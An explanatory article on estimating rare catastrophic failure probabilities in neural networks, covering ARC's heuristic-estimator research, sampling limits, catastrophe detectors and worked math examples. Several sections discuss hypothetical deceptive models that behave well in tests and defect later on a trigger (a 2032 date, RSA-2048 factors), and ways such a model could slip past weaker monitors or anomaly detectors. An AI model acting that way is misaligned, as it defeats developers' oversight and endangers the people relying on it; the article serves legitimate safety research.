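# Heuristic arguments for estimating the probability of rare and out-of-distribution failures in machine learning systems

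## Why sampling cannot measure very rare failures

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model shows a given behaviour on a given distribution of inputs, when the behaviour is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. The usual way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model many times and count the failures. This works well for failures that happen once in a hundred runs, but hardly at all for those that happen once in a billion. Most of the work on an alternative comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. ARC's researchers try to estimate the rate by reasoning from a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output),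 without first observing a failure.

### The quantity to estimate

The standard example comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a September 2024 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI engineering assistant $M$ takes a project description $x$ and returns a suggested action $M(x)$. Nearly all its suggestions may be useful, but a rare one, such as the plans for a doomsday device, could cause harm on a large scale. ARC uses "catastrophic" narrowly, for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but not catastrophic in this sense.

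Two more objects turn the worry into a number. A catastrophe detector $C$ is a function, often itself a neural network, that returns 1 if an action counts as a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An input distribution $D$ specifies how likely each project description is. The failure probability is then

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

Building a good $C$ and choosing a sensible $D$ are hard problems, but suppose both are solved. An estimate of $p$ is still useful when the developer cannot simply run $C$ on every output and block whatever it flags. ARC's example assumes that doing so would take too much computation, which is plausible if $C$ is a slow deliberation among several other models. In some high-stakes situations, blocking the output is also dangerous because there is nothing safe to replace it with.

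$M$, $D$ and $C$ completely determine the failure probability, so finding it is a problem of calculation. (If $M$ makes random choices, we can treat the random bits as part of the input.)

### What a given number of runs can tell

Naive sampling means drawing $n$ inputs from $D$, running the model on each, and reporting the fraction that fail. On average the answer is right. The trouble is its spread. A single run is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability $p$, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

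$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The expected number of failures is $np$, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the number of successful runs. A relative error of 10% requires about a hundred failures. Solving the formula for $n$, as in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), shows that a relative error of $\delta$ requires $n = 1/(p\delta^2)$ runs. This problem is neither new nor specific to AI. *Safe Start* (2026), on decision-making under extreme risks, also starts from the observation that the relative error of the sample proportion grows without bound as $p$ shrinks.

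If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This chance drops to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so $n$ runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that an unobserved side effect can still occur, and that the limit may suggest a far higher frequency than the true one.

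Both warnings apply here. The table shows the calculations for a test of 65,536 runs ($2^{16}$), the budget that Wu and Hilton (2024) allowed each estimator they compared in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

| Failure probability $p$ | Failures expected in 65,536 runs | Chance of seeing at least one | Runs for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 66 | practically 100% | $10^5$ |
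| $10^{-5}$ | 0.66 | 48% | $10^7$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0066 | 0.7% | $10^9$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.000066 | 0.007% | $10^{11}$ |

At $p = 10^{-9}$, only about one in 15,000 tests of 65,536 samples finds a failure. That test gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high, and the rest give an estimate of zero. When a test finds no failures, the rule of three implies that $p$ is probably below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, but this bound would be the same if $p$ were $10^{-20}$ or if the model could not fail at all. As Wu and Hilton point out, the sample mean cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

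When $p$ is below $1/n$, sampling has a larger root mean squared error than guessing zero without running anything. The guess has an error of exactly $p$, while the error of sampling is about $\sqrt{p/n}$, which is larger than $p$ in this range. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the same threshold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

More runs reduce the error, but slowly. Wu and Hilton ran small models on $2^{32}$ inputs, about four billion, to obtain true values to compare with their estimates. At $p = 10^{-9}$, even that many runs would produce only about four failures, giving a relative error near 50%. Reaching 10% accuracy would require a hundred billion runs, which is infeasible for any model that takes substantial compute to run, and a developer would have to repeat them for every new version and every kind of failure.

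### Why one in a billion can still matter

The simplest reason is that a model handles far more queries in use than in testing. At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of $p = 10^{-9}$ per query means about one failure a day. Ten million test runs have a 1% chance of exposing such a failure, while a week of use has a 99.9% chance of producing one. ARC's tail-risk post notes that a model could therefore get through training without failing and fail later, even if its inputs in use looked exactly like those in training.

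The inputs a model receives in use usually differ from those on which developers trained or tested it. This difference is called distribution shift, and Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, gives it as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. A failure probability is defined relative to a distribution of inputs, so it can change when the distribution does. Suppose the engineering assistant fails on every request that combines three odd features, and that such requests make up a billionth of $D$. A user who finds the combination and sends only such requests will see a failure rate of 100%. "Jailbreaks", prompts that people craft to get round a language model's safety training, are a familiar example of deliberate distribution shift.

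A member of Hilton's audience asked why the failure rate on today's distribution should be informative about tomorrow's if the inputs are going to change. Hilton replied that anyone who trains against failures has to imagine plausible situations first, and that estimation at least lets the tester specify a broad family of situations without having to identify the exact one. That seems right, but it means that much depends on the choice of $D$.

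The most worrying case, though still hypothetical, is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects to act differently later. In Hilton's version, the model checks every input for signs of the current year and does what its developers want only while the evidence points to a year before 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model may notice that the rest of the news does not fit and keep behaving well. The tester would then count zero failures, as with a safe model.

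ARC's researchers argue in the tail-risk post that a rough estimate of failure probability would be enough to expose a deceptive model, even one that is very good at recognising tests. Such a model will presumably misjudge a test now and then, so its failure probability on a broad enough distribution is small but not zero. A catastrophic action is complicated, so a benign model will practically never take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model takes it deliberately whenever it mistakes a test for real use. If the rates were, say, $10^{-30}$ for the benign model and $10^{-12}$ for the deceptive one, an estimate that was off by a factor of a thousand would still distinguish them. The argument requires those mistakes to occur somewhere on $D$. ARC concedes that the method would miss a model that acts only on one particular input which the testers cannot produce.

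### Why a failed search proves little

The common remedy for rare failures is adversarial training, in which a red team of people or programs searches for inputs that make a model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs until it stops failing on them. This removes failures that the red team has found, but ordinary users may still enter inputs it never considered, attackers may search with more resources than it had, and a deceptive model may avoid failing whenever an input looks like a test. Wu and Hilton add that robustness against one search method generally transfers poorly to another.

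A long search that finds no failures is some evidence that there are none, and we can quantify how much. ARC's tail-risk post suggests treating the red team as a process that generates inputs, and so as another distribution $D$ with its own failure probability. If the team makes 10,000 independent attempts without finding a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the chance that its next attempt finds one, but this limit does not apply to anyone else's attempts.

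Cryptography provides examples where bad inputs exist but searching for them is hopeless. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of bits. It is quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. Suppose a model fails exactly when the hash of its input begins with a hundred zeros. If the input space is large, many such inputs exist, but no red team could feasibly find one. However, anyone who finds this rule in the network can treat the hash as random and immediately estimate the failure probability at about $2^{-100}$.

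### The proposal

ARC's proposal generalises that last step. An algorithm examines the structure of $M$ and $C$ for conditions that would jointly cause a failure, estimates how often each condition holds on $D$, and combines the rates, treating the conditions as independent until some argument shows that they are related. The result is a best guess, not a proof, and may change with further arguments. Developers could then use the estimate to choose between models, or train the model to reduce it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the advantage of this method is that it does not require even one sample on which the model behaves catastrophically.

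*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives an example in which a detector $C$ returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, so $p = 10^{-18}$. ARC estimates that measuring $p$ by sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs, while measuring the conditions separately would take only about three million. By the relative-error formula, both counts are too low, since a million runs leave a one-in-a-million rate uncertain by its own size. Measuring each condition to within 10% takes a hundred million runs, or three hundred million for all three, and leaves the product uncertain by about 17%. Direct sampling to the same accuracy would take about $3 \times 10^{19}$ runs, still a hundred billion times as many. The estimate from separate measurements depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together,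 the true failure probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

This line of work goes back to 2022, when Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They asked whether there is a general way to estimate mathematical quantities using deductive arguments that fall short of proof. An appendix introduced cumulant propagation, which passes an approximate probability distribution through a computation step by step. The tail-risk post of September 2024 applied these ideas to catastrophic failures in neural networks. According to the post, the new methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common and then reweights the results. The same year, Wu and Hilton systematically tested both approaches on small language models.

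In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) switched to a more specific goal, estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as naive sampling does with the same amount of compute. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this is always possible given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The first full result for deep networks came in May 2026, when Wu and colleagues showed that cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which announced the paper, compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to follow the network through training, which has not yet been done and which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for programming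 contests, have since opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks.

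## Specifying the failure and the inputs

Estimating a failure probability requires a catastrophe detector $C$ and an input distribution $D$. ARC says it does not know how to build a detector with the properties it needs and has only rough ideas for choosing the distribution. A bad choice of either would mislead a developer even if the calculation were perfect.

### Building a catastrophe detector

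A detector should have a reasonable chance of catching anything people would consider a catastrophe. It should also be possible for a useful model to almost never trigger the detector, since one that flags everything is worthless.

The default design in the Alignment Research Center's tail-risk post uses a weaker AI system, which the developers trust, to examine the actions that the stronger system $M$ suggests. To make up for its weakness, the trusted system can spend far more time than $M$ did, going through each part of a plan in detail. It can also question $M$ about the purpose of a part and look for inconsistencies in the answers, run experiments to verify $M$'s claims and look for side effects, and flag any part it does not understand.

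Such a detector can still miss catastrophes and raise false alarms. Let $a$ be the rate at which $M$ takes catastrophic actions on $D$, $r$ the share of those actions that the detector recognises, and $f$ the rate at which $M$ produces harmless outputs that the detector flags anyway. The measured failure probability is then

$$p = ra + f.$$

A small $r$ does surprisingly little to obscure the difference between a deceptive model and a benign one. In the earlier example, the deceptive model failed at a rate of $10^{-12}$ and the benign one at $10^{-30}$. A detector that recognised only one catastrophe in a million would divide both measured rates by a million, leaving their ratio unchanged.

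If $M$ is much more capable than its examiner, there may be catastrophic actions that the detector has no chance of recognising. A deceptive model that knew which ones they were could cause harm only through them, and its measured rate of catastrophe would then be no higher than a benign model's. A good average detection rate therefore does not protect against such a model.

False alarms cause trouble when they are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes. ARC compares the weaker system to image classifiers, which people can often fool into arbitrary errors by making the right changes to a picture. Some harmless actions might similarly fool the weaker system into raising an alarm, and some inputs might lead a benign model to suggest them. Suppose this happens at a rate of $f = 10^{-9}$. The benign model then has a measured rate of $10^{-9}$, and the deceptive one has a measured rate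 of $10^{-9} + 10^{-12}$, even if every real catastrophe is detected. The two differ by 0.1%, so an estimate that was off by a factor of a thousand could not separate them, though it would have been good enough without false alarms. Flagging everything unclear makes this worse, since it raises $f$ along with $r$.

For this reason Wu and Hilton want a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. This matters most when $D$ is broad, because $D$ then contains many bizarre inputs, and harmless models respond to those with bizarre outputs.

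An example from David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, shows the problem with a looser definition. In his post *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), part of a critical series called "Obstacles in ARC's agenda", he asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from the dictionary, to write at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". Matolcsi thinks that nobody could reliably estimate this, because a story can reach that ending in so many unlikely ways, and he offers it as a typical question that the method would have to answer. But a harmless model can write a story that ends with a villain saying those words, so this event would make a poor definition of catastrophe. A stricter definition removes some of the difficulty, but Matolcsi also points out that once the model can search the web, the answer depends on what the web contains, and a stricter definition does not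 change that.

The definition also has to be formal, but it can still cover informal properties. For example, Wu and Hilton show how to formalise "$M$ writes buggy code" by giving $M$'s output to GPT-4, asking it to think step by step about whether the code contains any bugs, and counting a failure if the response ends with "YES". This makes the event exact, but the event is GPT-4's verdict and not the presence of bugs, so GPT-4's mistakes enter through $r$ and $f$. The estimator also has to analyse GPT-4's reasoning as part of the computation.

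The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has given detectors little attention because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating the probability of failure than at finding a definition of failure whose probability is worth estimating. That may be the right order of work, but it leaves a large gap. ARC's *Mike's-Eye View*, which gives its author's own views rather than ARC's, describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda.

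### Checking every output instead

If a trusted model can recognise catastrophic outputs, a developer could have it check each one before anyone acts on it. A commenter on the tail-risk post argued that this approach, called trusted monitoring, would provide most of the same benefit as the estimate. The commenter reasoned that if the detector is a single quick pass through a small network, it takes little enough compute to run on every output. If it is a long deliberation with experiments and tools, the estimator has to predict how the deliberation will end, and no method in the post seemed able to do this. The prediction is difficult because the model selects one word out of thousands at each step of a written chain of reasoning, and such an abrupt choice is hard to approximate.

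In its reply, ARC accepted the harder of the two alternatives. It expected detectors to combine neural networks with things like Python and the scientific literature. It thought the step from one pass to a chain of reasoning was probably not that large, since an estimator would have to handle the concepts a network computes with even for one pass. ARC added that monitoring does not make the model itself unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers can train on whatever the monitor catches, but in some situations they have no safe action to fall back on in the meantime.

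The commenter accepted the point about fallbacks and asked whether an easily fooled detector would undermine estimation as it does monitoring. ARC agreed that the detector has to be reasonably robust, but thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough.

A monitor that catches one catastrophe in a million is useless as a filter, because the first catastrophe will almost certainly get past it. Used in an estimate, the same monitor understates the probability of catastrophe by a factor of a million, which is acceptable if the estimator can resolve much smaller probabilities. But the case for estimation then depends on an estimator that works on long deliberations, and ARC and its collaborators have so far tested theirs only on single passes through small or random networks.

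### Mechanistic anomaly detection

To deal with detectors that can be fooled, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which examines why an output looks harmless. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the method with a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Developers collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there, and find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that prediction. On a new input, they test whether the same explanation still applies. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture stays the same, but the usual explanation, that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms, no longer accounts for it. Similarly, an action may look harmless to the detector because it is harmless,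 or because $M$ carefully selected it to look so. ARC hopes to tell these cases apart by their mechanisms.

The main difficulty is that unfamiliar events can also be harmless. In Matolcsi's companion post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the training examples, and the AI honestly defends the diamond with its own swarm. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would classify tampering with the cameras as abnormal but this defence as normal. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only for stranger events. He adds that a scheming model may always act for the same reason, to gain power, so its eventual betrayal would in a sense have the usual explanation.

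ARC's answer to the nanobot problem relies on tampering being fragile. If we delete half the actions of an honest guard, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will all show that it is gone. If we delete half the actions of an AI that tampers with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. However, the test fails when the robber is also tampering with the cameras, because an honest guard that defends only half of them leaves the same kind of contradiction. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

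Experiments with simpler detectors have given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used the internal features of language models to flag data that differed substantially from the training environment. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and evaluations. ARC has mostly put the idea on hold. The *Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

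### Choosing the input distribution

The right $D$ depends on what the developer wants to learn. To predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, $D$ has to match the inputs that users send. Matolcsi is pessimistic about this. Suppose a model fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, a prompt has all three with probability $(2/10{,}000)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}$. But if one in a hundred prompts with any one of these properties has all three, the probability is $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 250,000 times higher, and two examples of each property would probably not reveal the correlation. Because the correlation exists in the world, analyzing the model's weights won't necessarily reveal it either.

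According to Matolcsi, ARC usually answers that an estimate has to reflect such a correlation only if the model's weights do. He finds this reasonable for catching a scheming model but not very useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model's weights rarely contain information about how often it will go wrong by chance.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mike's-Eye View* suggests learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the world's data this way, deliberate data poisoning aside. In the simplest example, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output from its weights.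 ARC has spent little time on harder cases, and this approach would still miss a correlation too rare to appear in the samples.

To find hidden failures, a developer can use a distribution quite unlike ordinary use, provided it includes the inputs that matter. Wu and Hilton suggest making it "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. One way is to add noise to the training data. As more noise is added, the result approaches the uniform distribution, which includes any catastrophic inputs that exist. But most of its inputs are meaningless, and its catastrophic ones may be unlike those that arise in practice. ARC thinks reducing failures on random inputs might still help somewhat.

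More realistic inputs could come from a red team that uses other AI systems to rewrite training examples or invent new ones. The red team's whole procedure then serves as $D$. Wu and Hilton tested only distributions that choose each token (a word or piece of a word) independently, but they propose using a generative model next. The drawback is that the estimator would also have to analyse the generator, which is itself a network trained on real data.

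Hilton suggests that randomness could help against the model that waits for 2032. The testers do not know who will be president then, so a made-up newspaper article that names one person may not be convincing. They can randomise the name, and every other detail they are unsure of, in the hope that some combination will be convincing. Matolcsi objects that it is very hard to describe a distribution in which every sample is realistic, and harder still to predict that a model might misbehave on it when nobody can point to an example. Hilton's proposal needs only some of the samples to be convincing, but the rarer those samples are, the smaller the failure probability that the estimator has to detect.

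### From an estimate on D to a failure rate in use

We can calculate how small it has to be. Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs in deployment, and suppose that no input is more than $R$ times likelier under $Q$ than under $D$, so that $Q(x) \le R\,D(x)$ for every $x$. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model fails gives

$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[C(M(x)) = 1] = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} Q(x) \le R \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} D(x) = Rp.$$

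The failure rate in deployment is therefore at most $R$ times the failure probability on $D$. The condition on $R$ means that we can regard $D$ as a mixture in which one draw in $R$ comes from the deployment distribution.

Suppose the testers get everything about a future newspaper article right except six details, and choose each at random from a hundred possibilities. They hit the true combination once in $100^6 = 10^{12}$ draws, so $R = 10^{12}$. To guarantee a deployment failure rate of at most $10^{-3}$, they need $p$ to be at most $10^{-15}$. Establishing this by sampling would take about $3 \times 10^{15}$ runs without a failure. If their estimator can be too low by a factor of a thousand, its estimate must be $10^{-18}$ or less.

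A rate of $10^{-3}$ is also far too high for an event that must never occur. With the same $R$, a deployment rate of $10^{-12}$ requires $p$ to be at most $10^{-24}$.

The bound is often pessimistic. If the model's failures are unrelated to the six details, the failure rate in deployment is $p$. But a deceptive model comes close to the worst case, because it fails only on inputs that look real, and those are more common in deployment.

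Some deployment inputs may also violate the condition. If a share $\delta$ of them does, those inputs can add at most $\delta$ to the failure rate, and the bound becomes $Rp + \delta$. Estimating $p$ more accurately does not reduce $\delta$, so developers who want a guarantee of $10^{-3}$ need some other reason to believe that fewer than one deployment input in a thousand violates the condition.

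The uniform distribution avoids this problem but makes $R$ extremely large. The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a uniform distribution over prompts of a hundred tokens gives each prompt a probability of about $10^{-468}$. If one of those prompts makes up a thousandth of deployment inputs, $R$ is at least $10^{465}$, and a guarantee of $10^{-3}$ requires $p$ to be at most about $10^{-468}$. This is the probability of a single prompt, and even very rare false alarms from the detector would be far more probable.

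### Inputs that only the model can foresee

A deceptive model might wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce. Matolcsi describes Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for today's computers to factorise. The factors are quick to check, and somebody will probably find them one day. If each factor is 1,024 bits long, a random guess has about a $10^{-308}$ chance of being one of them. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would therefore be tiny, and Matolcsi expects that it would be indistinguishable from noise in training. An ARC researcher who replied to the series counted this among the most serious objections it raised, but added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve it.

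Hilton mentions that an estimator might get around some of these puzzles by accepting a distribution that the tester only describes, such as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", even if nobody can produce a sample from it. A tester could similarly specify inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. This would remove the enormous $R$, but only for puzzles that the tester had thought of. ARC's tail-risk post describes a hypothetical model that predicts some future input from obscure sociological principles, which no tester would think to specify.

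For these cases, ARC hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so the estimate should use any information the model has that a certain input will arrive. The *Mike's-Eye View* suggests obtaining this information by monitoring training and adding each fact the model learns to the explanation that the estimator receives. A plan would then raise the estimated probability of catastrophe even if it relied on science unknown to humans.

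Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what "as well as the model knows" means, and still cannot explain one of its two possible senses. In that sense, the knowledge consists of probabilities that training has built into the weights without the model ever representing them explicitly. In the other, a scheming model has estimated how likely its signal is, and the developers need to extract that estimate. Matolcsi thinks this is just the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, getting a model to reveal what it knows when it would otherwise withhold it. The estimate would be in the one moment when the model makes its plan, so he does not see how passing distributions of inputs through the network would help find it.

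His biggest worry is whether low probability estimation works at all. When he wrote, the evidence was a mathematical result in a toy setting and a simple method that performed worse than importance sampling. He still thought that training models against whole distributions of inputs could be fairly useful, even with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. ARC has since outperformed sampling on wide random networks, which addresses part of his worry. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything about dates or puzzles that an estimator would need to extract.

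## Estimating without counting failures: the presumption of independence

Number theorists reason from structure to make good guesses about many quantities that they can neither calculate nor prove much about. ARC wants to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm that works on neural networks.

### A best guess about twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an easy way to guess how common they are. A whole number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$. Near 10,000, this comes to about one pair in every 85 numbers.

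The multiplication is where the presumption of independence comes in. If we have estimates for the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ and know of no connection between them, we estimate

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \approx \Pr(A)\Pr(B),$$

and we change the estimate if we notice a connection later.

The estimate for twin primes needs several corrections. If $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If $x$ is not a multiple of 3, the chance that $x+2$ is also not a multiple of 3 is 1/2 instead of the usual 2/3, so we multiply by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, the factor for 7 is 35/36, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. Together these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

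Some corrections are far larger. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes $x$ and $x+1$, until we notice that one of the two is always even. Other connections are much harder to spot. For the equation $a^3+b^3=c^3$, assuming independence gives a probability of 1 that a solution in positive whole numbers exists, and predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which by this reasoning had a 5% chance of happening. There are no solutions of any size, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, but showing this takes difficult algebra.

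Christiano and colleagues stress that a probability of 1 reached in this way covers only the uncertainty due to chance, not the risk that somebody has overlooked a connection. A failure probability of $10^{-18}$ leaves out that risk too.

### The heuristic estimator

Christiano and colleagues ask whether one program could do this kind of reasoning for any mathematical quantity. They call such a program a heuristic estimator. It takes a formal definition of a quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, and returns a best guess of the value of $X$, written $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. With no arguments, it returns a default guess.

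Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when 30 apparently unrelated bits, each as likely to be 1 as 0, are all 1. The estimated probability that it outputs 1 is $2^{-30}$. If an argument shows that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double. For a neural network, $X$ is the formula for $p$ with all the weights written out, and an argument might be that two of the conditions for failure depend on the same neuron.

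A heuristic estimator is modeled on a proof checker, a program that reads a statement and a supposed proof and decides whether the proof is valid. A proof checker can't settle a statement until it receives a valid proof, and after that no further argument can change the result. A heuristic estimator always gives an answer, but it has to combine several arguments because a later one may undermine an earlier one.

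Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(aX+bY) = a\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X) + b\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y)$ for the same set of arguments.
- For any proof that $X \ge 0$, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
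- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
- If no argument connects $X$ and $Y$, then $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(XY) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X)\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y)$.

An estimator can easily violate these requirements. Consider one that uses only proven upper and lower bounds and returns their midpoint. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more about them. The estimator returns 1/2 for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. Exactly one of these products is 1, so they sum to 1, but their estimates sum to 2. A sensible guess for each is 1/4.

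In 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, which tracks selected correlations through a circuit, sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores one more requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. According to Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), there is still neither a satisfactory list of properties nor an estimator that has them.

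We also can't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ should raise the estimate to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the sum is $-1$, so the valid proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. This can happen by chance, but someone who chooses arguments to mislead can usually make it happen. Wu warns that cherry-picked arguments may be able to push an estimator to any wrong answer. A developer who wanted to release a model could therefore look only for arguments that lower $p$, and each of them might be correct.

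By this definition, naive sampling is also a heuristic estimator. ARC wants a deductive estimator, which works forward from the definition of a circuit to its behaviour. Suppose a circuit has 20 input bits, and so about a million possible inputs, and it returns 1 on all of the thousand inputs tested. Sampling estimates its average output at about 1. A deductive estimator that starts at 1/2 corrects its guess for only those thousand inputs and arrives at about 0.5005. Christiano and colleagues concede that the sample is far more convincing here. They still want the deductive estimate because it requires a reason for the circuit's behaviour, and that reason can be found without seeing the behaviour first.

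### Three clauses worked in full

The Alignment Research Center's tail-risk post gives a small formula on which we can follow every step. It has five variables, each true or false with equal probability, and three clauses that must all hold:

$$(x_1 \lor \neg x_3 \lor x_4) \land (\neg x_2 \lor x_3 \lor \neg x_5) \land (x_2 \lor \neg x_4 \lor x_5).$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". A clause fails only if all three of its parts are false.

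| Clause | Fails only when |
|---|---|
| $x_1 \lor \neg x_3 \lor x_4$ | $x_1$ is false, $x_3$ is true, $x_4$ is false |
| $\neg x_2 \lor x_3 \lor \neg x_5$ | $x_2$ is true, $x_3$ is false, $x_5$ is true |
| $x_2 \lor \neg x_4 \lor x_5$ | $x_2$ is false, $x_4$ is true, $x_5$ is false |

Each clause therefore holds with probability 7/8. If we treat the clauses as independent, the formula holds with probability $(7/8)^3 = 343/512$, or about 0.670.

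We can correct the estimate by considering the clauses in pairs. The first clause fails only if $x_3$ is true and the second only if $x_3$ is false, so they cannot both fail. Both hold with probability $1 - 2/8 = 48/64$, compared with $49/64$ if they were independent. The difference, $-1/64$, is their covariance. The other two pairs have the same covariance, because the first and third clauses fail only for opposite values of $x_4$, and the second and third only for opposite values of $x_2$. The correction for each pair is its covariance times the 7/8 probability that the remaining clause holds, or $-7/512$. The three corrections total $-21/512$ and lower the estimate to $322/512$, or about 0.629.

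What remains is a three-way term that no pair of clauses reveals. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three clauses, each equal to 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The term is the average of $(a-\tfrac78)(b-\tfrac78)(c-\tfrac78)$. When every clause holds, which has probability 5/8, this product is $1/512$. When one clause fails, which has probability 3/8, it is $-7/512$. The average is $-2/512$, so

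$$\frac{343}{512} - \frac{21}{512} - \frac{2}{512} = \frac{320}{512} = \frac58.$$

This is the exact answer, since 20 of the 32 possible assignments satisfy the formula.

All four corrections arise because any two clauses share a variable with opposite signs, so at most one clause can fail at a time. Anyone who notices this can skip the corrections and subtract the three clauses' failure probabilities, 1/8 each, from 1. Such a shortcut matters a great deal in a larger formula, because twenty clauses have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million possible corrections altogether. An estimator cannot include them all, so the arguments it receives should identify the ones that matter.

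### Rare events

Assuming independence overestimated the probability in the three-clause formula by only 7%. For rare events, both the benefit of the assumption and the possible error are far larger.

In the Alignment Research Center's example of a detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions, $p$ is $10^{-18}$, and measuring the conditions separately takes far fewer samples than direct sampling. The advantage grows with the number of conditions. In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires 20 features of the network to be active at once, each with probability 1/100, so the probability under independence is $10^{-40}$. Ten thousand runs would measure each of the 20 rates to within about 10%.

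Suppose that a single property of the input, present in one of every $10^9$ inputs, causes all three conditions. The true failure probability is then just over $10^{-9}$, and the estimate of $10^{-18}$ is a billion times too low.

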